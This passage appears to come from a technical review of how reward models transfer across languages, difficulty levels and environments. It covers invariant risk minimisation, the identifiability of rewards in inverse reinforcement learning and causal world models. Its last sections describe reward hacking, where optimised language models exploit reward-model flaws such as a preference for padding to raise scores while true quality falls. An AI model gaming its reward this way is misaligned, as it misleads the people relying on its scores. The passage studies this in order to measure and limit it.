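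Guidance improved the ordinary models' accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, raising one model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 40% to 54.6%. It lowered the reasoning models' accuracy in eight of nine combinations, by at most five percentage points. In the ninth, it raised the accuracy of a reasoning model built on Llama from 24% to 41.5%, the largest change in the experiment. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that guidance doesn't help reasoning models, but they don't explain this exception.

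To find out why guidance failed, they tried to predict the reward model's scores from the activity in each of its layers. A simple formula could do this fairly well from the second layer onward for reasoning models' text, but only from much later layers for ordinary solutions. Early layers mostly represent a text's surface features, so the scores for reasoning models' text may depend more on those features.

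Dontsov and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to separate the reward model's internal activity into thousands of features. Of the 50 features most characteristic of reasoning models' text, 40 responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters. This is only limited evidence that formatting affects the scores, because they selected features that distinguish the two kinds of text, and formatting is one of the most obvious differences between them. They also did not change these features to see whether the scores would change.

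Other results suggest that no kind of shift is always harder. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that process reward models trained on mathematics did about as well on programming as those trained on programs. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a model that predicts whether an AI agent will complete a task. When trained on one language model's attempts, it scored 0.795 on those of a new model, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a second language model to the training data raised this to 0.835, close to the 0.86 it achieved on familiar models. But on new benchmarks, it did no better than a version without this training.

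### Has the picture changed since 2023?

None of these studies repeated the 2023 tests on newer reward models, so the comparison is indirect. Newer models can follow fairly subtle requests about style, which a model that only recognised helpful, knowledgeable writing could not do. But their performance still varies widely between tests. A reward model may do well on familiar subjects or writers and much worse when the prompt asks for another style, the labels follow another standard or a different kind of model writes the responses.

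Many developers hope that *generative* reward models, which produce a judgement as text, will close these gaps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that they generalise better than models with a scoring layer. An early result in *Generative Reward Models* (2024) supports this. Reward models with a scoring layer, trained on reasoning problems, did poorly on other kinds of task, while a language model simply asked to judge the responses reached 78.0%.

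More recent evidence is less favourable. The best model with a scoring layer matched the best generative model on Zhou and Li's benchmark. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained a generative reward model on three specialist areas and tested it on general chat, where its accuracy rose from 59.4% before training to 61.0% after. The training did no harm outside those areas, but most of the model's ability there came from the original language model.

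### From problems people can check to problems they cannot

Transfer would be most valuable where people can't check the answers. Developers could train a reward model on problems that people can judge reliably, then use it on harder ones, but they couldn't directly measure its accuracy there. Clymer and colleagues propose estimating that accuracy by testing reward models on similar shifts between problems that people can check.

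Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, provide some of the best evidence for this approach. They trained both their language models and their reward models on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, then tested them on all five. The reward models scored individual steps as well as whole solutions. In the main method, *weighted voting*, a language model writes many solutions, the reward model's scores are added up for each final answer, and the answer with the highest total is chosen.

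A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on 500 test problems with this method, using 1,024 solutions per problem. Majority voting over 256 solutions, without a reward model, reached 43% to 46%. The improvement was especially large on levels 4 and 5. Sun and colleagues also used their reward models for reinforcement learning. The resulting language model, with human supervision only on the easy problems, did better than models trained on solutions or final answers from all five levels.

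This is better evidence than accuracy on a fixed test set because the reward model had to help choose among hundreds of solutions, and a convincing solution with the wrong final answer earned no credit. Some features that correlate with correctness may also do so less strongly on harder problems. If fluent, confident solutions are usually right on easy problems but often wrong on hard ones, a reward model that relies on fluency will become less accurate as difficulty rises.

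But transfer from easy to hard problems isn't reliable in every subject. In Clymer and colleagues' study, a reward model trained on easy programming problems did slightly worse on hard ones than a rule that picks the likelier text. None of the methods that read internal activity beat that rule on the hard problems either.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the problems in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found that language models transferred less well as the gap between training and test difficulty grew. The study tested models that answer questions, not reward models, but it suggests that successful transfer from level 3 to level 5 of a school competition is weak evidence of transfer to problems that no person can solve.

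Success on harder problems also does not guarantee success under other kinds of change. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy planning tasks generally helped language models with harder ones, but it barely helped or even hurt performance when the same kind of task appeared in a different representation.

A reward model can also improve final answers while missing many errors. On *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM accepted 90.8% of correct steps but caught only 42.9% of incorrect ones. Such a model can still be useful when many of the candidate solutions are correct, but its tendency to accept wrong steps would matter much more when nearly all of them are wrong.

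The most serious difficulty is that the labels can barely distinguish a reward model that scores whether a solution is correct from one that scores whether a capable person would judge it correct. On problems that people can check, the two will almost always agree, however hard the problems are. Both would therefore pass a test of transfer from easy to hard problems, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. They disagree only on problems where capable people are wrong, which are the problems the method is meant for.

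Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgement. They suggest adding tasks where language models outperform people but the right answer is known, such as predicting the next word of a text. A reward model that only imitated human judgement would make human mistakes on such a task, and the test could detect them.

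## When success across environments proves that the right thing was learned

In the experiments described so far, success on new data ruled out some shortcuts but not others. Theorists have worked out when success in several environments would rule out all shortcuts. Some of their theorems concern predicting a label from features whose relation to it varies between data sources, and others concern inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour.

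### Keeping what stays the same

*Invariant causal prediction*, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, rests on the idea that a cause keeps its relation to its effect when other conditions change. If people choose a response because it is correct, their preference for correct responses should be about equally strong in English web questions and Spanish medical questions. But the relation between their choices and the number of headings depends on who wrote the responses, so it may differ between the two sources. A method that compares sources could keep the features with a fixed relation to the label and discard the others.

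The original method needs a list of candidate causes, such as the columns of a medical data set. Nobody has such a list for text or images. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which learns the features as well. It splits a predictor into a feature extractor Φ, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a set of weights β, which turns those numbers into a prediction. If R_e(Φ, β) is the predictor's average penalty in environment e, and there are E training environments, the method solves this problem:

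minimise (1/E) × Σ_e R_e(Φ, β)

subject to: β minimises R_e(Φ, β) in every training environment e

The first line minimizes average prediction error, as ordinary training does. The second line allows only features for which the same weights are best in every environment. If the best weight on length were 2 in English and 6 in Spanish, no single weight would be best in both, so the extractor could not pass length on as a feature. Ordinary training would keep length because it helps on average.

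This constraint is hard to impose exactly on a neural network, so in practice researchers replace it with a penalty on the gradient of R_e with respect to the weights β. This gradient is zero when β is already optimal for environment e.

### How many environments are enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed when this method finds the right features. In their model, every example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature, both with normally distributed noise. Stable features have an average of y times μ_c, where μ_c is the same in every environment, and changeable features have an average of y times μ_e, where μ_e varies between environments.

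This model suits comparisons between two responses fairly well. Let y be +1 if the first response is better and −1 if the second is, and let each feature measure the difference between the two. Swapping the responses flips the sign of the label and every feature, so the feature averages for the two labels are exact opposites, as the model assumes.

Let d_e be the number of changeable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data in each environment and a linear relation between the features and what the predictor sees. They prove that the outcome depends on how E compares with d_e:

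- If E > d_e, and the environments are not specially aligned, every predictor that satisfies the constraint and makes any use of its features ignores the changeable ones. It therefore works in every possible environment.
- If E ≤ d_e, and the averages μ_e are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses changeable features and makes fewer errors in training than the best predictor based on stable features alone. The method will prefer that predictor.

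When E ≤ d_e, a predictor that uses *only* changeable features can also beat the stable one if those features are informative enough. A combination of changeable features passes the constraint if its relation to the label is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation that the combination must satisfy, and when there are too few equations, some combination always satisfies all of them.

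### A shortcut that looks invariant

A small example shows how convincing such a combination can be. Suppose there are two changeable features, extra length and extra formatting, each with noise of standard deviation 1. In English training data, the better response leads by an average of 1 on length and 3 on formatting. In Spanish training data, it leads by an average of 3 on length and 1 on formatting. The better response also leads by an average of 1 everywhere on one stable feature, a noisy signal of correctness.

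Neither length nor formatting satisfies the constraint alone, but their sum does. The best weight on a feature with average μ and unit noise is 2μ, so the best weight on length is 2 in English and 6 in Spanish. The sum of length and formatting, divided by √2 to keep the noise at 1, has an average of (1 + 3)/√2 = 2.83 in English and (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 in Spanish, so its best weight is 5.66 in both languages.

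The next table gives the ranking accuracy of three rules. The last rule uses all three features, with the weights the method would assign.

| Data | Average lead on length and formatting | Length and formatting | Correctness signal | All three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (training) | 1 and 3 | 99.8% | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| Spanish (training) | 3 and 1 | 99.8% | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| Korean (new) | 2 and 2 | 99.8% | 84.1% | 99.9% |
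| Conflict test (new) | −2 and −2 | 0.2% | 84.1% | 1.0% |

A developer who trained on English and Spanish and tested on Korean would see nearly perfect transfer from a rule that ignores correctness. The rule that tracks correctness would score much lower, at 84.1%. The rule with all three features uses correctness but gives it so little weight that it fails the conflict test almost as badly as the rule that ignores it.

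Adding languages need not help. If the leads on length and formatting also added up to 4 in a hundred more languages, as 0 and 4 or 5 and −1 do, the shortcut would stay at 99.8% in every one. There would then be far more environments than changeable features, but they would have the special alignment that the theorem excludes. Adding a single training environment in which the better response led by 2 on length and trailed by 1 on formatting would rule out the shortcut, because the best weight on the combination would fall from 5.66 to 1.41 and only the correctness signal would still satisfy the constraint.

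### Rules that recognise familiar data

Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain a more pessimistic result for neural networks, which can use nonlinear features. They construct a predictor that checks whether the changeable features resemble those of some training environment. If they do, it uses only the stable features. Otherwise it uses all the features, as an ordinarily trained predictor would.

This predictor almost always agrees with the ideal one on the training data. For example, with 100 changeable features and one choice of the constants in the theorem, the two differ on at most about four training examples in a million. But in an environment far enough from all the training environments, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input. If the correlations there reverse strongly enough, it is almost always wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the method is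 reliable only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ordinary training should work too.

The proof establishes that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would produce it. Nobody has shown that real reward models check for familiar data in this way. Still, the result means that no amount of success near the training environments can rule out the possibility.

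In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that this construction needs environments that barely overlap, and they give a simpler example of failure without that requirement. A stable yes-or-no feature matches the label 90% of the time, while a changeable one matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When the changeable feature matches only 10% of the time, the linear version of IRM that researchers use in practice has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor, even with unlimited data.

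### Stable features and intended ones

Most developers train reward models on pooled data without an invariance constraint, so none of the guarantees applies directly. The theorems still help in judging transfer tests, because a test in a new environment eliminates a rule only if the rule's relation to the label changes there. All the translations of one benchmark therefore count as roughly one environment when testing whether a reward model relies on length.

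A more basic difficulty is that the theorems treat whatever is stable as the right thing to learn. Wu and colleagues collected dialogue data separately in three languages, and length had almost the same relation to the label in all three. A method that keeps stable features would probably keep length, unless the training data also included a source such as POVID, where the better answer is usually shorter.

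An invariance method can also make the opposite error and remove features that are part of what the developers want to measure. Where the right answer depends on culture, the features of a good answer relate differently to the label in different countries, so the method would discard them as unreliable. The relation between features and label can also change simply because graders apply different standards.

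Invariance is thus a good guide to the intended property only when that property has the same relation to the label in every environment and each of its correlates has a different relation to the label in at least one.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a researcher watches an expert act and tries to work out what reward the expert is maximising. Watching the expert in more than one environment can sometimes prove that the researcher has found the right reward.

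At each step the expert is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a new state s′. The environment's *dynamics* give the probability of each possible new state, and the expert's *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 one step later is worth 9. The theory usually assumes that the expert also values some randomness, so better actions are more probable but no action has a probability of zero.

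For such an expert, the logarithm of an action's probability equals the value of taking the action minus the value of being in the state. The value of the action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

where V(s) is the value of state s and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. This version sets the weight on randomness to 1. The researcher can observe the policy and the dynamics but not V. As Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, any choice of V yields a reward for which the observed policy is optimal. In an environment with 100 states, that leaves 100 numbers completely undetermined.

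Two different rewards can produce the same behavior under one discount factor and different behavior under another, as an example adapted from Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows. A commuter can go straight to the office or stop at a café on the way. Suppose we raise the reward for entering the café by 90 and lower the reward for going on from there to the office by 100. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the changes cancel because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the commuter behaves exactly as before and an observer can't tell the two rewards apart. If γ later falls to 0.8, the detour gains 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10 under the new reward, which may be enough to change the route.

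### What a second environment adds

Now suppose that another expert maximises the same reward under different dynamics. The formula must give the same reward for both experts, for every state and action:

log π₁ + V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂ + V₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′)]

The unknowns are the two lists of state values, so |S| states give 2|S| unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that a researcher can recover the reward up to an additive constant exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank 2|S| − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same number to every reward changes no decision.

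The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. In a grid of 100 squares, changing how often the agent slipped to a neighbouring square was enough. Changing only the discount factor also worked.

A reward that exactly explains both experts' behavior must then be the true one, apart from the constant. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem, the probability that a wrong reward passes is therefore zero.

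Some ambiguity about the reward can remain however many environments are used. If the state includes the weather and the agent cannot affect it, a bonus for sunny days never changes the agent's decisions, whatever the dynamics. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the full reward in such cases. The learned reward may still transfer. In a grid with wind, a reward fitted to four experts, each facing a different wind pattern, was good enough to train an optimal agent for wind patterns that none of them had faced. The researchers could not identify the true reward, but that would matter only if the agent moved to a world where it could control the wind.

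A wrong reward can therefore transfer perfectly. Rolland and colleagues also work out when transfer is certain. A reward fitted to experts in two environments is sure to work in a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. In that case, success in the third environment cannot help to choose between the rewards that fit the first two, because all of them would succeed. Choosing between them requires an environment where some would fail.

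Assumptions about the form of the reward can replace variety in the environments. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) shows that if the reward depends only on the current state, one environment can identify it up to a constant, under a rank condition that holds with high probability when there are many states. Rolland and colleagues give a similar example, a 400-state model of a firm's investment. The behavior of two experts left the reward ambiguous, but the researchers could recover it exactly once they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment).

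### When the reward fits only approximately

These results assume that the researcher knows each expert's policy exactly. With limited demonstrations, the researcher can find only rewards that fit approximately, and an approximate fit can be badly misleading. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) illustrates this with an environment that has a good state, worth 1 unit per step, and a bad state, worth nothing.

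One expert's environment leads to the bad state 75% of the time, whatever the expert does. Another's leads there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises this probability by a small amount β. Both experts act almost at random because their actions hardly matter. The true reward with its sign flipped, which penalises the good state, therefore explains their behaviour almost perfectly.

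The rank condition holds for any β above zero, so someone who knew the two policies exactly could rule out the opposite reward, but a modest number of demonstrations would not be enough to do so. In a new environment where the agent can choose to leave the good state, an agent trained on the opposite reward leaves whenever it can and loses about 4.8 units of value.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle θ, which measures how differently the two environments constrain the reward. Suppose a fitted reward makes both experts optimal to within an error of ε. They prove that an agent trained on it, under any dynamics, loses at most

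ε / (C × sin²(θ/2))

where C is a constant that depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. The bound can also be enormous. With the usual measure of randomness, five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one of the factors in 1/C is 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this covers the worst case and may be far too cautious. In their experiments with wind from different directions, stronger wind made the angle larger, and the fitted rewards transferred better.

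Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments with similar dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that one environment can never guarantee transfer to different dynamics, however small the difference. The two results are compatible partly because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards. Without a limit, a difference hidden in the original environment can outweigh everything else after a tiny change. In the café example, a fall in γ from 0.9 to 0.89 adds only 1 to the value of the detour. If the hidden changes had been 9,000 and 10,000 instead of 90 and 100, the same fall would add 100.

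Skalse and Abate also allow the reward to depend on the state that the agent reaches, which creates a further ambiguity. In their example, when an agent on a slippery grid tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One possible reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Suppose both give the opposite values for moves to the left. Trying to go right then gives an average reward of 1 under either function, so both lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where the agent always goes where it intends, the first function makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

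### Choosing the environments

If environments differ so much in what they reveal, choosing them carefully should help. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner pick the dynamics for each demonstration. After a warm-up that uses every environment in turn, their method estimates which environment would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and uses that environment for the next demonstration.

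They prove that the loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments then shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments are available. A new environment adds a further error if it depends on some aspect of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations cannot reduce that error, because only a different set of environments would reveal the missing information.

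In an experiment with 100 mazes, a version of the method without the warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. When Villin and colleagues made all the environments equivalent, choosing between them brought no benefit. With a very mixed set, they tested the rewards learned from 100 demonstrations in 1,000 new environments. The worst-case loss was 0.13 with chosen environments, 0.20 with environments taken in turn and 0.24 with a single fixed one.

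The method often selected mazes with no solution. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same. A test can therefore be informative even in conditions where nobody would want to use the system.

Villin and colleagues study only small environments that a computer can list completely, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They also assume that the expert is optimal and that the learner knows how much randomness the expert prefers, but they extend the results to experts who deviate somewhat from this.

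### Text has only one set of dynamics

These results fit language reward models less well than they might seem to. Suppose a model gives a single response y to a prompt x and the conversation ends. There is no next state, so the formula becomes

r(x, y) = log π(y|x) + V(x)

Apart from the reference model and the constant β, this is the implicit reward described earlier plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Like the bonus for sunny days, that amount never changes which choice is best. The ambiguity that a second set of dynamics would remove is therefore mostly harmless here.

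Switching from English to Spanish doesn't change the dynamics either. In every language, each word a language model writes is added to the end of the text. A new language changes which prompts and responses occur, but the theorems of Rolland and colleagues require the same states and actions to have different consequences. A reward model's success in 20 languages therefore doesn't meet their condition, even though the languages could be called "several environments".

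The main uncertainty about a reward model concerns the many pairs of responses that nobody compared. The theorems assume that the researcher has seen how the expert acts in every state, so they cannot rule out a shortcut that affects only those pairs.

They are more relevant to AI agents that take many steps. When an agent books travel or repairs software, its actions may have different effects on different websites or computer systems. A reward learned from experts on one system could reward actions that were useful only because of how that system behaved. Observing experts on systems that respond differently would help distinguish their goal from the actions they used to reach it, much as it does in the grids. But these environments have far too many states for anyone to check a rank condition.

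### Success under every change

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove more generally, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, that an agent making good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. This result holds whatever the agent's design and training.

In their setting, an agent sees some of the variables in its environment and makes one decision. The *utility* is a known function of the decision and the environment, and *regret* is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best possible decision. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it can also predict the effect of changing a variable from outside.

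The proof extracts the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose that decision A is better than B by an amount a under one change to the environment, and that B is better than A by an amount b under another. A researcher tells the agent that the first change will occur with probability p and the second otherwise. A is then the better decision exactly when p × a exceeds (1 − p) × b. If the agent switches from B to A at p = 0.25, then 0.25a = 0.75b, so the researcher can infer from the agent's decisions alone that a is three times b. Richens and Everitt prove that enough measurements of this kind reveal all the causal relations among the variables that affect the utility, including variables that the agent never observes.

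The reconstruction is exact for an agent with no regret, except in rare environments whose probabilities happen to make a causal relation undetectable. If the agent has a little regret, the reconstructed probabilities are slightly wrong, with errors proportional to the regret, and weak causal relations may be missed. This matters for a reward model that relies mostly on correctness and slightly on length, because that slight reliance may reduce accuracy very little under most changes.

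### What "large enough" demands

The set of changes in the theorem is huge. It contains every *local intervention* on every variable that matters, and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with some function of that value, for instance by fixing it, adding a constant to it or reversing it. A yes-or-no variable can be left alone, set to yes, set to no or reversed, so ten such variables allow 4 to the power of 10 combinations, about a million, before any mixing.

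Richens and Everitt expect that success under a smaller set of changes still implies some causal knowledge, but less. Which knowledge it implies would depend on the changes. For example, if the relation between length and quality stays the same in new languages and subjects, success there implies little about whether the reward model relies on length.

The kind of variety a system has handled also matters. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that agents able to achieve many different goals in one unchanging environment must contain a model of how that environment responds to their actions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends this result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. But such a model can leave some causal relations undetermined, so coping with changes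 to the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals within it. By analogy, a reward model that can judge many kinds of request has passed an easier test than one that still judges well when the usual correlations change.

### How far reward models meet the conditions

Choosing the better of two given responses is the type of decision that Richens and Everitt study, and the utility could be 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Their proofs also require that the decision not influence the environment. This is true while a reward model ranks a fixed test set, but not when a language model trains on the scores, because the scores then affect which responses the reward model judges later.

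The theorem describes an agent that knows which change has occurred, while a reward model receives only a prompt and two responses. The theorem also covers a system that succeeds without knowing about the change, because that system could ignore the information if it had it.

Reward models do not meet the theorem's central condition, which is low regret under every change. For instance, the reward model that Wang and colleagues trained did worse than guessing when style opposed correctness. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about such models, even if they do well in other languages.

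Better performance may also require better data. Richens and Everitt show that an agent can adapt to changes in both the features and the labels only if its training data reveal which causes the other, and data from a single unchanging source generally cannot. For example, long responses may win comparisons because people like length, or because knowledgeable writers both write more and make fewer mistakes. Both explanations can fit the same comparisons equally well, but only under the first would padding help a response from a writer who knows nothing. Distinguishing them requires changing the length of responses while keeping the content fixed, or making an assumption about the cause.

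Even a reward model that met every condition would have learned what causes the graders' labels, so it would reproduce the graders' mistakes.

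## Why a reward model that transfers can still be exploited

Suppose every response has a quality q between 0 and 1 and an amount of padding l between 0 and 10. Padding wastes the reader's time, so the true value of a response is q − 0.1l. But a reward model has learned the score q + 0.3l, which rewards padding.

The test pairs differ by 1 in quality and by at most 2 in padding, and the reward model ranks all of them correctly. Even when the worse response has 2 more units of padding, it gains only 0.6 points from them and loses 1 point on quality. Accuracy would be 100% in every language where the pairs differ by these amounts, even in a conflict test where the worse response always has more padding.

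The response with q = 1 and l = 10 gets the highest possible score, 4, but its true value is 0, the same as a response with neither quality nor padding. The best response, with q = 1 and l = 0, has a true value of 1 and a score of only 1.

How close a language model comes to the fully padded response depends on how hard developers optimise it. Suppose that half of its original responses have quality 1 and half have quality 0. Whatever the quality, each further unit of padding is half as common as the one before. Training with a KL penalty, which weights each response by e^(score/β), then gives these averages:

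| Penalty strength β | Average score | Share with quality 1 | Average padding | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.80 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 73% | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 88% | 4.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 3.54 | 98% | 8.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 3.97 | over 99% | 9.9 | 0.01 |

Light optimisation improves the responses, because the gain in quality outweighs the extra padding. Stronger optimisation keeps raising the score but lowers the true value, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. The reward model and its 100% test accuracy are the same in every row.

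### Why search differs from a new language

A reward model's rare mistakes usually stay rare in a new language, because the responses change for reasons unrelated to those mistakes. But optimisation favours responses with high scores, including those the model overrates, so overrated responses become more common.

Even purely random errors have this effect. Suppose that the score is the true value plus an unrelated error, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true value of a response with a known score:

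expected true value = average true value + (score − average score) × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true value and E is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, but a response that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better than average, because half of its lead is error.

In this simple case the true value still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues point out that it would fall only if something else changed, such as the distribution of the errors. In the padding example, the error grows with padding, which makes responses worse, so the highest scores go to the responses that padding harms most. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that strong optimisation moves a language model toward kinds of responses that were rare in the reward model's training data,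 and that superficial features can dominate the scores of such responses.

### Overoptimisation in experiments

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and validate smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's responses.

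The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which best-of-n reaches at about 1,400 drafts. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the gold score using data for up to 1,000 drafts and then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

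Larger reward models and more training data allowed more useful optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also expected reward models with the same held-out loss to be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this, which counts in favour of fixed tests. But their reward models had the same design and learned from the same gold model, so they may have had similar weaknesses.

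A year later, Eisenstein and colleagues got less reassuring results from 25 reward models trained on real preference data. The models were nearly equally accurate on data like their training data, but when one model's highest-rated response was selected from several, models with other pretraining seeds rated it much lower. Using larger reward models did not close this gap. During reinforcement learning on summarization, the reward models' rankings increasingly diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

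Eisenstein and colleagues tried to reduce exploitation by combining five reward models, for example by taking the median of their scores. This helped, especially when the five had different pretraining seeds, but not where all five made the same mistake. Language models trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Agreement among reward models is therefore a poor safeguard against a shortcut they all share, and so is agreement among translations of one test.

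Overoptimisation also occurs when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined this for DPO and similar methods. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. A correction for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

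### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. Suppose that M is the number of comparisons, K the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, and σ the standard deviation of true reward among responses. Let p be the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In their theoretical model, the average gain in true reward can never exceed

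σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt, there are about 2pM relevant responses. The best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is roughly σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so no method can use the comparisons to gain much more than this value at n = 2pM. Once the amount of optimisation, K, exceeds about log(pM), further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

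Adding data therefore raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises it by only 8%. When Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

The proof assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the comparisons, but real reward models do generalise to them. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well preference data generalise between prompts. On this reading, a tenfold improvement would support only 2.3 more units of KL divergence, because the limit depends on the logarithm of p. Better transfer would help, but it would not make a reward model safe to optimise without limit.

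### Why a fixed test cannot certify a correction

Developers who discover a bias often try to remove it, for instance by subtracting points for length, and then check on a test set that the score no longer depends on length. In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues proved a strict limit on what such a check can show.

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections to a reward model's score by comparing a language model trained on the corrected score with one trained on the original. A correction succeeds if it raises true reward without changing other features that have no bearing on true reward, such as how confident the responses sound. If true reward doesn't rise and another such feature changes, they call the result *reward bias substitution*, because the pressure to exploit the score has moved from one feature to another.

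They prove that no measure computed from a fixed test set can tell these cases apart, even if it uses the true reward of every test response. The proof uses an example with three features, which we can call length, confidence and correctness. True reward is correctness alone, the original score is the sum of all three, and the corrected score leaves out length. The features are uncorrelated in the test set but may be correlated in the language model's own responses.

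If those responses follow a normal distribution in which each feature has a variance of 1, training on a score moves each feature's average by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, divided by β. If the feature is itself rewarded, the sum includes 1 for its correlation with itself. When the correction stops rewarding length, the average of confidence therefore falls by its correlation with length, divided by β, or rises if that correlation is negative. The same holds for correctness. The next table shows four starting language models with β = 1.

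| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | −0.5 | Slightly negative | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so any measure computed from the test set must have the same value in each row. Yet the correction helps two of the language models and harms the other two.

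The result depends on the test responses being distributed differently from the starting language model's responses. A developer who draws the test responses from the starting model and knows β can reweight them by e^(score/β) to estimate what training would do. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

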